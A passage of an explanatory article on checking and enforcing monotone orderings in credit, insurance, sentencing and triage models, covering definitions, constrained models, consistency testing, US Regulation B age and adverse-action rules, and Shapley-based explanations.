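# Checking and enforcing monotonicity in AI decisions on credit, insurance, sentencing and triage

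## What it means for a decision to respect an ordering

Monotonicity in automated decision-making means that when one fact about a case gets worse and nothing else changes, the result never moves in the wrong direction. For example, missing more payments never raises a loan applicant's credit score, and becoming sicker never moves a patient down the queue.

Two invented applicants, Ruth and Colin, apply for the same loan. Their applications show the same income, debts and kind of job, and differ only in missed payments over the past two years. Ruth missed one and Colin missed two. The bank's model scores Ruth at 640 and Colin at 655. The bank lends at 650 and above, so Colin gets the loan and Ruth does not.

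A monotone ordering is a rule that forbids this outcome. When a given input gets worse (or better) and nothing else changes, the output may not move the other way. Ruth and Colin form a violation, which is a pair of cases that differ only in the ordered inputs and have outputs in the wrong order.

### The definition

Write x for the full list of inputs in one case, f for the model, and A for the set of inputs with a known direction. Then f is increasing in A if

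f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ is at least x on every input in A and equal to x on all the rest.

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this individual monotonicity to distinguish it from pairwise monotonicity, which ranks two inputs against each other. In their example, the probability of default (PD), a model's estimate of the chance that a borrower fails to repay, should rise with the number of past-due payments. A credit score should fall as missed payments increase, so one enters them with a minus sign to apply the same definition.

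The monotonicity condition uses ≤ rather than <, so a second missed payment that leaves the score unchanged does not violate it. A model that gave every applicant the same score would therefore satisfy any ordering.

Some papers, including *Talking Trees* (2025), state the property for one input at a time. This is usually equivalent to stating it for several inputs at once. If the probability of default never falls when missed payments rise, and never falls when debt rises, then raising first one and then the other cannot lower it either. This reasoning requires that the intermediate case, with more missed payments and the same debt, be possible. If a file records both "missed payments ever" and "missed payments this year", a new missed payment raises both counts, and there may be no applicant for whom only the second count changes.

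The "all else equal" condition is essential to the definition, but real cases seldom meet it. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, looked at consumers over a three-month window in which a major negative item dropped off their credit reports. For 29% of them, the score stayed the same or fell. This isn't evidence of a violation, because other entries changed in the same three months. Some people missed a payment or ran up their card balances.

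Dropping the all-else-equal clause makes the requirement too strict. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call the property with the clause "weak" and also define a "strong" one, in which an applicant whose income is at least as high as another's must get at least as large a loan, whatever their other inputs. Two applicants with equal incomes must then get equal loans, so the model has to ignore everything except income.

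### Why most pairs of people have no order

An ordering on several inputs at once is a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of cases but not others. If Ruth has fewer missed payments than a third applicant but a lower income, the ordering does not determine which of them should score higher. Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic classification*, call two cases comparable if one is at least as high as the other on every ordered input, and incomparable otherwise.

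Comparable pairs quickly become rarer as inputs are added. If k inputs were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two random people came out ahead on all of them would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is one half for two inputs and about 1 in 500 for ten. *Fuzzy k-Nearest Neighbors with monotonicity constraints* (González, García and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of comparable pairs in 12 data sets, which ranged from 12.6% to 70.7% and averaged about a third. The share was 49.8% in an artificial set with two inputs, close to the formula's result. Most of the other sets had a much higher share than the formula gives (58% in one with nine inputs), presumably because good values on one input tend to go with good values on others and because coarse scales produce many ties.

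Those 12 data sets have a direction on every input, which makes the count look better than it otherwise would. Credit models are usually only partly monotone. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used economic reasoning, earlier literature and the training data to set directions for inputs in five public credit data sets. The share of inputs given a direction ranged from 4 of 20 in a German consumer data set to 41 of 64 in a set of Polish company accounts. Koklev left an input free where the evidence was ambiguous, and categorical inputs such as the purpose of a loan have no natural order. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an entry in a lending challenge with FICO data, describes a similar request for monotonicity on "several" of 23 variables.

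Under the definition above, the ordering applies to two people only if they match exactly on every free input. Hardly any two people in a real loan book do, so checks tend to compare a real applicant with an invented one, created by changing only the real applicant's ordered inputs.

### Scores and final decisions

An ordering can apply to a model's score or to the decision that someone bases on the score, and the two can come apart.

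Suppose the bank uses a single cutoff and approves everyone with a score of at least t. If x′ scores at least as high as x and x gets the loan, x′ gets it too, so ordered scores guarantee ordered decisions. But decisions can be ordered even when scores are not. If the bank had set its cutoff at 600, both Ruth and Colin would have had their loans, and a check of approvals alone would have found no violation. Their scores would still be in the wrong order, and if the bank set interest rates by score, Ruth would pay more. Counting flipped decisions therefore gives a lower figure than counting misordered scores.

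If the cutoff varies, decisions can violate the ordering even when the scores respect it. A bank that raises its cutoff at noon can refuse an applicant that afternoon who is better than one it accepted in the morning, and a loan officer who overrides the model can do the same.

A less obvious violation can occur when a model chooses among several grades. In an example by González and colleagues, the grades run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The model's probabilities for these grades are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the weaker case, and 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the stronger. These probabilities respect the ordering because, for every grade, the stronger case is at least as likely to reach that grade or a higher one. But the most probable grade is 3 for the weaker case and 2 for the stronger. Choosing the median grade instead (the first at which the running total of probabilities reaches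 one half) gives 3 for both, which removes the violation without changing the model.

### Why ordered data are not enough

A model may fail to learn even an obvious ordering from its training data (the past cases from which it learns) for two reasons, both shown in the table. Cases 1 to 5 are an example by Sharma and Wehrheim; case 6 is invented.

| Case | Income ($ thousand) | Children | Contract length | Loan | Origin of the answer |
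|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1 | 20 | high | training data |
| 2 | 25.0 | 0 | 2 | no | training data |
| 3 | 17.8 | 3 | 5 | no | training data |
| 4 | 25.5 | 2 | 15 | medium | training data |
| 5 | 39.0 | 0 | 11 | medium | training data |
| 6 | 45.0 | 0 | 12 | no | invented extra case |
| 7 | 30.0 | 0 | 9 | high | tree that fits cases 1–5 |
| 8 | 30.0 | 0 | 10 | medium | tree that fits cases 1–5 |

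Case 6 breaks the ordering within the data. This applicant has a higher income and a longer contract than case 5 and the same number of children, yet got nothing. Perhaps the loan officer made a mistake, or knew something that isn't in the file. If the data record outcomes instead of decisions, chance alone can break the ordering. Suppose Ruth's true risk of default is 7% and Colin's is 9%, and their defaults are independent. Then Ruth defaults and Colin repays in about 6 of 100 such pairs, while the reverse happens in about 8. A small sample can easily show the wrong order, and a flexible model may learn it.

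When the first five cases alone are sorted by income or by contract length, the loan never falls as that input rises. Sharma and Wehrheim give a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, that training on these cases could produce. It first checks whether the contract is shorter than 10. For these shorter contracts, an income of 30 or more gets a high loan and a lower income gets none. For contracts of 10 or longer, an income of 50 or more gets a high loan and a lower income gets a medium one. The tree reproduces all five cases, but for the same income and number of children, it gives a high loan at contract length 9 and a medium one at 10 (cases 7 and 8).

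None of the five training cases combines a short contract with an income of 30 or more, so the data don't constrain what the tree does there. They constrain it little elsewhere, because the all-else-equal rule applies to only one of the ten pairs of cases. That pair is cases 2 and 5, the only two with the same number of children.

### The models and the measures

An ordering is easier to see in some models than in others. A logistic scorecard, the traditional tool of lenders, assigns points to each answer on the application, adds them up and converts the total into a probability through a fixed S-shaped curve. An additive model generalises this by summing separate curves, one for each input, sometimes with a few terms that take two inputs. In both, a person can check an ordering by looking at the points or the curve for one input. If the curve for missed payments never moves in the wrong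 direction, and no two-input term involves missed payments, the ordering on that input holds for every applicant.

Boosted trees add together the outputs of many small decision trees, which are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts the weights. In both kinds of model, the effect of a missed payment can depend on income, age of the account and anything else in the file, so an ordering that holds for one applicant may fail for the next. FICO's *Trusted AI* says that without constraints, a traditional machine learning model is often fully monotone only by "dumb luck". FICO has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a constrained alternative, but the tree above shows the same problem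 on a smaller scale.

Two measures of model quality recur in this field, AUC and calibration. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random bad case (say, a borrower who defaulted) as riskier than a random good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. For example, about 5 in 100 borrowers with a PD of 5% should default. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, since halving every PD would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. Both measures pool the results of many borrowers, so a model that does well on both can still rank Ruth and Colin in the wrong order.

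### Checking answers that nobody can mark

Both measures also require outcomes that are often unknown. A bank can't observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Similarly, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that no one can verify a prediction of reoffending if the suspect is in jail. For some decisions, such as what sentence to impose, people disagree about what would count as a correct answer.

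Software engineers faced the same difficulty earlier. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output is too hard to verify, such as one that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester may be unable to tell whether a path of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path back must have the same length, so the tester can swap the end points and run the program again. If the two lengths differ, the program has a fault. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes the practical benefit that testers can generate test cases in bulk without working out the right answer to any of them.

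Fluri and colleagues apply this to AI models, including one that they asked for bail decisions. In their general form, if the inputs stand in relation P, then the correct answers, whatever they are, must stand in relation Q. For instance, a team's chance of winning a tournament cannot exceed its chance of surviving the group stage. When a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

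When estimates violate a monotone ordering, one can also calculate the minimum size of the error. Suppose Ruth's score of 640 stands for a PD of 9% and Colin's score of 655 for a PD of 7%, but Ruth's true risk is no higher than Colin's. Correcting the order requires lowering Ruth's PD, raising Colin's, or both, by a total of at least 2 percentage points, so at least one of the two estimates is off by 1 point or more. One can work this out before either loan has run its course.

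This conclusion depends on the assumption about the true risks. If an extra missed payment really did go with lower risk among people like these two, the model could be right about both. In sentencing, there is no true sentence to estimate, so the ordering reflects a view of justice instead. A violation then means that no policy consistent with that view could have produced both answers.

One violating pair is enough to show that a model breaks an ordering, but a search that finds none may have looked in the wrong places. Even a model with no violations may be useless. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) ran 21 models through 50 kinds of consistency test on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and graded questions, e.g. whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A dummy that ignored the input and spread its probability evenly over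 the possible answers scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance.

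## Deciding which orderings to demand

Someone has to write down the orderings before a model can be tested for violations or a constrained model (one that must respect stated orderings) can be trained. The data don't determine which orderings belong on the list. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, gave a direction to seven inputs in a set of 1,000 German loan applications. Koklev gave one to only four inputs in the same data, presumably in part because Cole and Williamson turned some categories, such as bands of savings, into numbers, while Koklev treated categories as having no order.

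### A published list

FICO published a list of directions with the data for its lending challenge. Quartz reported that the data come from real, anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. According to *Heloc credits*, a chapter about these data, they cover 10,459 applicants, of whom 5,000 repaid within two years, and most of the inputs have a direction. Eight of FICO's labels are below. "Increasing" means that the estimated risk must not fall as the input rises. A delinquency is a late payment, and an inquiry is a lender's check of someone's credit report, typically after an application.

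| Input | FICO's label |
|---|---|
| Months since the most recent delinquency | decreasing |
| Worst delinquency or public record in the last 12 months (a code) | decreasing for codes 0 to 7 |
| Worst delinquency ever (a code) | decreasing for codes 2 to 8 |
| Total number of credit accounts | no constraint |
| Accounts opened in the last 12 months | increasing |
| Percentage of accounts that are instalment loans | no constraint |
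| Months since the most recent inquiry, ignoring the last 7 days | decreasing |
| Inquiries in the last 6 months | increasing |

The labels on accounts constrain the estimate less than they seem to. Opening an account raises both the number opened in the past year and the total number of accounts, and the total has no required direction, so the borrower's estimated risk can fall without any violation. The label on recent accounts applies only when comparing two borrowers with the same total, one of whom opened more of those accounts in the past year. A new inquiry, by contrast, raises the number of inquiries and soon shortens the time since the last one. Both changes point towards higher risk, so the two labels together ensure that another inquiry never lowers the estimate if nothing else changes.

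### Grounds for an ordering

A required ordering can be justified by knowledge of how the risk works, an ethical principle, or the incentives the model creates. The justification determines what could show the requirement to be wrong.

Most of the orderings demanded of credit models are based on knowledge of what causes default. Koklev reasons that a larger loan, or more debt relative to income, puts more strain on a borrower, so the probability of default should rise with both. For companies, it should fall with profitability and rise with leverage (reliance on borrowed money). These are empirical claims, so evidence can overturn them.

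An ethical ordering doesn't depend on what predicts the outcome. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, propose two principles: do not penalise good attributes, and favour the less fortunate when two people don't differ in any other relevant way. These principles are "deontological" because they govern how a model may treat each person, whatever the average results. For example, parking illegally for longer should never lower the fine, and waiting longer in an emergency room should never move a patient back in the queue.

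Wang and Gupta show that models break such rules even in simple settings. They trained a neural network to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from just two inputs, undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Even with 19,064 training cases, the network rated students with an LSAT score of 15 and a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with the same LSAT score and an average of 3.5.

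Wang and Gupta applied the principle of favouring the less fortunate to 619,327 requests for classroom funding. They required that a project from a poorer school never score below an otherwise identical project from a richer one. Richer schools can still have a higher average score, because their projects differ in other ways, but they prove a limit on the gap. If no score is negative and no combination of the other inputs is more than C times as common among richer schools as among poorer ones, the richer schools' average is at most C times the poorer schools' average. This is because the richer schools' average could not fall if they all became poor and kept their other inputs, and adjusting for the mix of projects that poorer schools actually submit then lowers it by a factor of C at most. In a model with 28 inputs, orderings on poverty and on the number of students reached cut the largest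 gap in selection rates favouring a richer group over a poorer one from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

Cole and Williamson base their requirements on two kinds of resentment an applicant could feel. Class resentment arises when someone with the same qualifications would have scored higher as a member of another demographic group. Score resentment arises when someone scores lower than a person who differs only in having worse qualifications. A model causes neither if it doesn't use group membership as an input and satisfies the orderings on qualifications.

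Cole and Williamson also show that trying to treat groups equally can break an ordering. In a simulated admissions process with a single test score, a model gave the majority group 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. Adding a penalty for the gap cut this ratio to 1.13. But everyone with a test score between 0.9 and 4.0 now had a lower chance than someone at 0.9, because most of the higher scorers were majority applicants. When they also enforced the ordering, the ratio was 1.11 and a higher score never lowered an applicant's chance.

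Incentives matter where people can change an input. If paying later improved a credit score, customers who knew this would have a reason to pay later. Chen and Ye point out that such a fault may never show up in the data. Borrowers would avoid combinations of inputs that lower their scores, leaving few examples in the training data.

There can be more than one reason to demand the same ordering. Koklev expects larger loans to carry more risk. Cole and Williamson, who say they chose their directions "intuitively", order loan size too, but their reason is that nobody should gain by asking to borrow more. That reason would still hold if larger loans turned out to be safer, all else equal, while Koklev's would not.

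### When the grounds conflict

In criminal justice, there are reasons to order by age in either direction. Younger offenders reoffend more often than older ones on average, so a forecast of reoffending should be higher for them. But as Wang and Gupta note, many societies expect a juvenile to receive no harsher a penalty than an adult for the same crime.

Both orderings can hold if one applies to a forecast and the other to a sentence. If a single score serves both purposes, it must never rise with age and never fall with age, so it cannot depend on age. This can happen in practice, since Chen and Ye describe COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as a guide to bail, sentencing and parole decisions. When Cole and Williamson trained their own models on data about defendants with COMPAS scores, they imposed an ordering on the counts of past convictions but not on age. That avoids the contradiction,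 but it allows the model to score a defendant worse for being young.

A single entry sometimes mixes different grounds for an ordering. Chen and Ye want the predicted probability of reoffending to rise at least as much with a past felony as with a past misdemeanour (a less serious crime), because felonies are more serious. Seriousness is a reason for a heavier sentence, but it doesn't establish that a felony is a stronger sign of future crime, which is a factual question. They add that offenders might otherwise prefer committing a felony to committing a misdemeanour. This second argument is about incentives, and it assumes that offenders know the model very well.

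Cole and Williamson suggest asking people which of two individuals should get the better outcome, then training the model to agree with their answers. Such a poll could help with orderings demanded on ethical grounds, but it is a poor way to find out whether larger loans default more often.

### Orderings between two inputs

The rule about felonies and misdemeanours is an example of pairwise monotonicity, since it ranks one input against another. Let a be the number of more serious events, b the number of less serious ones and z all the other inputs. The estimated risk f must already be increasing in both a and b. Chen and Ye's weak form then requires that

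f(a, b + c, z) ≤ f(a + c, b, z) for every c > 0, whenever a = b.

The strong form requires the same inequality for all values of a and b, equal or not.

The weak form compares two people whose felony and misdemeanour counts are swapped. For example, someone with three felonies and one misdemeanour must not get a lower predicted risk than someone with one felony and three misdemeanours. Under the strong form, changing any misdemeanour to a felony must never lower the predicted risk, whatever else is on the record.

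The strong form is sometimes too strict. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, say that one recent credit inquiry should count for at least as much as one older inquiry. But they see no clear order between five recent inquiries with no older ones and two recent inquiries with three older ones. The fifth recent inquiry may add little, and having inquiries in both periods may be a bad sign.

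Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, call the strong form monotonic dominance. For a smooth model, it means that the slope of f in a is always at least as large as the slope in b, and neither is negative. Slopes depend on units, and comparing a late payment with a dollar of debt requires a conversion rate, so they also define a scaled version. They found monotonic dominance hard to use because it restricted their models too much. Range dominance was easier to apply. It requires only that moving a from its lowest to its highest value changes the output at least as much as doing the same with b.

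### Late payments of 30, 60 and 90 days

Lenders often record late payments by how late they were. *Give Me Some Credit*, a data set from the competition site Kaggle, has separate counts of payments 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and 90 or more days late. Chen and Ye (2023) argue for the strong form here, meaning that a longer delay should always count at least as much as a shorter one.

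Chen and Ye fitted four models to data on about 121,000 borrowers, using three quarters for training and the rest for testing. An ordinary neural network had an AUC of 0.795 and an additive model 0.798. An additive model with the weak form of monotonicity reached 0.800, and a partly additive model with the strong form reached 0.802. They saw no significant difference in accuracy.

The plain additive model violated even the weak form. Once borrowers had more than one late payment, delays of 30 to 59 days counted for more than delays of 60 to 89 days. Chen and Ye didn't check the order in the ordinary network, whose effects are harder to plot separately. Their weakly constrained additive model produced these contributions to the risk score:

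| Length of delay | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Suppose one of Colin's two missed payments was 60 to 89 days late and the other more than 90. His late payments contribute 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.1. Now he is 30 days late with another payment. If he pays at once, the total becomes 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If he waits another month, he has two delays of 60 to 89 days instead, and the total is 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, which makes him look safer than if he had paid at once.

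These numbers are log-odds, so the extra 0.5 multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65. If the rest of Colin's file gave him a PD of 50% after paying at once, his PD after waiting would be 38%.

This happens because a second 60-day delay adds only 0.3, while a first 30-day delay adds 0.8. An additive model uses the same curve for 30-day delays whatever the other counts are. To satisfy the strong form, the smallest step on the 60-day curve must therefore be at least as large as the largest step on the 30-day curve. This is a severe restriction when each further late payment matters less than the one before. If the 60-day curve is flat anywhere, the 30-day curve has to be flat everywhere, so the model ignores 30-day delays.

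Chen and Ye's solution was a joint term for all three counts. It gives Colin 3.1 if he pays at once and 3.2 if he waits, so he no longer gains by waiting. But there is hardly any penalty for waiting either. For a borrower with no other late payments, a delay of 30 to 59 days and one of 60 to 89 days both contribute 1.7 when rounded to one decimal place.

### Traps in writing the list

Some effects change direction. For example, very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous. If a triage model's predicted risk can never fall as blood pressure rises, the model cannot rank a patient with a dangerously low reading as more urgent than an otherwise identical patient with a normal one. Koklev gives age as an example in credit (US law has its own rule on age there) and advises leaving such inputs unconstrained unless there is good evidence for a single direction. Gupta and colleagues propose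 unimodality, which requires the risk to have a lowest point and never fall as the input moves away from it. A simpler option is to replace blood pressure with two inputs, the amount above the normal range and the amount below it, and require that the risk never fall as either increases.

Other inputs cannot change on their own. Credit utilisation is a borrower's card balance divided by the credit limit, so a balance of $3,000 and a limit of $10,000 always mean a utilisation of 30%. If a model uses all three numbers, no two real borrowers differ only in utilisation. Suppose the specification requires risk to rise with balance and with utilisation but sets no direction for the limit. Repaying $1,000 lowers both balance and utilisation, so it cannot raise the estimated risk if the model obeys the orderings for every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. But if the bank raises the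 limit to $15,000, utilisation falls to 20% and the estimated risk may still rise or fall, because the limit has no required direction. Whoever writes the list of orderings should therefore check it against changes that can actually happen.

Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem with house prices. Adding a bedroom without enlarging the house may lower the price because the rooms get smaller. Their scaled joint monotonicity constraint instead requires the price to rise when bedrooms and floor area increase together in a set ratio.

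Missing values can reverse an ordering without anyone noticing. In the FICO data, negative whole numbers stand for missing values. Suppose a borrower who has never been delinquent, and so has no "months since the most recent delinquency", is recorded as −7. Under FICO's label, risk falls as the months increase. A model that applied this rule to the raw column would have to rate the borrower as at least as risky as someone who was delinquent last month, all else equal. Putting missing values in a separate yes-or-no input avoids this. FICO similarly limits its labels for the worst delinquency to a stated range of codes.

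Numbers may also stand for categories that have no order. Chen and Ye (2022) describe a widely used Taiwanese credit-card dataset that codes education as 1 for graduate school, 2 for university and 3 for high school, but uses 0, 4, 5 and 6 for "others". An ordering on this column would place the "others" coded 0 beyond graduate school and those coded 4, 5 or 6 beyond high school.

The repayment column in the same data is harder to interpret. Positive values are months of delay. According to Chen and Ye, −2 means that the customer didn't use the card, −1 that they paid in full and 0 that they carried a balance over. Chen and Ye were unsure how to rank these three values and left them out when they checked how default rates changed with delay. Wang and Gupta took negative values to mean that the customer had already paid, and ordered the column so that nobody would lose by paying early. If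 Chen and Ye are right, this ordering also prevents the model from rating an unused card as riskier than one paid in full, a comparison that has nothing to do with paying early.

The direction of a trend in the data can be the wrong one to demand, as the Taiwanese data show. The default rate rises as the delay in September grows from zero to three months, then falls at four months. Chen and Ye's unconstrained additive model learned falling curves for several of the monthly delays. They suggest that debt collectors may have pressed the most overdue customers into paying, or that many high-risk customers never entered the sample because they couldn't get credit. Treatment can also distort the pattern, as when asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients because those with asthma had received more intensive care.

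The data cannot show which explanation is right, but the answer affects the case for the ordering. If debt collectors get long-overdue customers to pay, the lower default rate is real for a bank that uses them. Risk would then no longer justify the ordering, but incentives still would, because customers shouldn't gain by paying later.

Koklev chose the directions without using the test data, which makes the later measure of accuracy fairer, and checked that the codes ran in the intended order. Even with these precautions, the training data alone are not enough to justify a direction, because a chance pattern in them can become a rule that the model must follow everywhere. When a direction is in doubt, leaving the input unconstrained is safer, since a wrong direction can reduce accuracy far more than a right one does.

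## What the rules on lending and insurance ask for

Neither the main US regulation on credit discrimination, nor US guidance on bank models, nor the EU's AI Act requires a monotone model by name. Vendors nevertheless often present monotonicity as something regulators insist on. FICO, for example, calls reasonable model behaviour "an absolute requirement" for gaining the confidence of lenders, customers and regulators, and offers monotonicity as a way to achieve it, but gaining a regulator's confidence is different from obeying a rule. The US credit regulation does contain one explicit ordering, which concerns age, and other rules indirectly encourage lenders to use monotone models.

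### Older applicants for credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which makes a partial exception for age. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a credit scoring system to use age to predict repayment if it assigns no "negative factor or value" to an elderly applicant's age.

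The definitions are in eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which reproduces the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation. "Elderly" means 62 or older. A factor, value or weight is negative if it is less favourable to elderly applicants than the lender's experience warrants. It is also negative if it is less favourable than the one for the younger age class that the lender treats best. A lender has to avoid both. If p(a) is the number of points for age band a, and w(a) is the number that the lender's own experience would justify, then every band e of people aged 62 or older needs

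p(e) ≥ w(e), and p(e) ≥ p(y) for every band y below 62.

Here is an invented scorecard that satisfies the rule:

| Age band | Points the bank's data justify | Points the bank gives |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 25–39 | 22 | 22 |
| 40–61 | 40 | 40 |
| 62 and over | 34 | 40 |

Based on its data alone, the bank would take 6 points away from borrowers when they turn 62, which the second inequality forbids. If the data justified 46 points for the oldest band, the first inequality would require the bank to give that band at least 46.

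This is an ordering between two groups, and it is weaker than monotonicity in age. The bank could lawfully give people under 25 more points than people in their thirties. It could also lawfully split the oldest band and give 48 points to those aged 62 to 69 and 41 to those aged 70 or more, if its data justified no more than that, even though the score would then fall with age. A score that never falls with age always satisfies the second inequality, but it fails the first if older borrowers have repaid so well that their record justifies more points than they get.

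The definition suits a scorecard, where age has its own points, but in a boosted tree or a neural network the effect of age can depend on all the applicant's other data. Under the broader wording of the official commentary, the system must treat applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. This translates naturally to f(e, z) ≥ f(y, z) for every age e of 62 or older, every age y under 62 and every set of other inputs z, where f is the credit score. A tester could check this by changing only the age on real applications.

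That test would sometimes be stricter than the law. Some lenders use separate scorecards for different ages. Under the commentary, if one card covers applicants in their twenties or younger and another covers everyone else, the system does not count as scoring applicants on age, because the elderly share a card with a wide range of younger people. But the two cards may give different points for the same answers, so a 28-year-old could score 655 on the first card and a 64-year-old with an otherwise identical file could score 640 on the second. The test would report these two applicants as a misordered pair.

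If the bank used a separate scorecard for people aged 60 and over, the system would count as scoring age. The bank would then have to ensure that the system assigned no negative factor to the age of elderly applicants "as a class". Those words suggest a comparison of groups, so it is unclear whether one misordered pair would breach the rule.

Only some scoring systems may use age in this way. The lender must base the system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, develop it for a legitimate business purpose, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* sets no fixed interval for revalidation, but the system has to keep meeting professional statistical standards. Any other system is "judgmental", and a lender using one may consider age only to assess another element of creditworthiness,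 such as whether an applicant's income will last until the loan matures.

A major revision of Regulation B in 2026 left the age rule in place. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on July 21: the CFPB removed disparate impact (liability for neutral practices with unequal effects), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added conditions for special-purpose credit programmes.

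Regulation B has no comparable rule for financial inputs. Its section on evaluating applications does not require a higher total income to count in the applicant's favour. A lender may ignore income altogether, but if it uses income, it may not discount part of it because the money comes from a part-time job or a pension.

### Reasons for turning someone down

The pressure to make income count in the expected direction comes from a different part of Regulation B, which requires a US lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific main reasons for its decision, called adverse action reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to pick these reasons from a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, either for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants.

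Suppose a model has learned an income curve that peaks at $50,000 and falls after that. The bank refuses an applicant who earns $70,000 and makes the first of these comparisons (the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Card balances | 28 | 34 | 6 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 32 | 2 |

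If a model lowers an applicant's score as income rises, a letter denying the loan may give income as the main reason. The applicant will presumably read this as "income too low" and may take on extra work, which lowers the score further. Giving the reason as "income too high" would be accurate but absurd, because anyone who acted on it would give up earnings to get a loan.

Regulation B nevertheless permits the first letter. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant, and gives the age of a car as an example.

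The law doesn't allow a lender to make the reasons for its decision look better. If the model penalised a high income, giving "income too low" as the reason would be false. A lender whose model produces embarrassing reasons has to disclose them or change the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects the demand for accuracy with the law's purpose of preventing discrimination, since a lender could otherwise give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

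The CFPB issued separate circulars on these notices, including one in 2022 on decisions made with complex algorithms, but withdrew them on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and its official commentary still apply.

Several researchers have argued that these notices are a reason to make credit models monotonic. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that without monotonicity, applicants can't tell whether the value named in a notice was too high or too low, and may overshoot when they try to correct it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes that every credit model should satisfy the expected orderings, because the reasons won't be reasonable otherwise. Its own example constrained six of ten inputs. Regulation B itself does not require monotonicity.

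### Why ordered models give sensible reasons

The connection between orderings and reasons follows from the arithmetic of the explanation methods. In a complex model, a factor has no points of its own, so lenders often use Shapley values. In the simplest version, the lender takes one approved applicant as a reference and switches the inputs, one at a time, from the approved person's values to those of the person it refused. An input's contribution is the average change in the score when its turn comes, over all possible orders of switching. For income, each change being averaged has the form

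f(refused person's income, other inputs) − f(approved person's income, same other inputs).

The two terms differ only in income, so individual monotonicity covers the comparison. If the refused person earns more and the score never falls as income rises, none of these changes can be negative, and neither can their average. Income therefore cannot be a reason for the refusal, although it can be in an unconstrained model.

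Lenders usually compare the applicant with a group of people and average the results. With a monotone model, income can then appear as a reason only if the applicant earns less than at least one member of the group. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the score along a path from the reference to the applicant, if the path is straight. Both results require the model to be monotone for the intermediate cases too, which mix two people's data and may not resemble any real applicant.

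McBurnett, Sembolini and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, compared the reasons from constrained and unconstrained models in four ways:

| Models compared | How they obtained the reasons |
|---|---|
| Constrained neural network and an unconstrained proxy model with the same inputs | directly from the constrained network, and from the proxy |
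| Constrained and unconstrained neural networks | points lost relative to the maximum |
| Constrained and unconstrained neural networks | SHAP (a set of methods for estimating Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients |
| Constrained and unconstrained boosted trees | SHAP |

They report that in all four comparisons, the unconstrained models gave consumers "nonsensical" explanations that could harm anyone who acted on them, while the constrained models gave logical explanations that consumers could use to improve their scores.

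The second comparison, "points below maximum", can produce such nonsense. It measures how far each input leaves the applicant from the best score the model could give. If the income curve peaks at $50,000, everyone who earns more loses points for it. In a model whose score never falls as income rises, the top of the income range always gets the best score, so only people below the top can lose points for income.

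The result calls for some caution. The researchers worked for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a constrained neural network. Their "every case" refers to four ways of building and explaining models, so it doesn't show how many consumers would receive a nonsensical reason. The outcome is also partly built in, because if an explanation makes sense only when it points in the expected direction, a model that can't point in any other direction is bound to do well. The first comparison also matters less today, because lenders now widely accept that proxy models don't explain the original model accurately enough for these notices.

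### When a curve has good reason to bend

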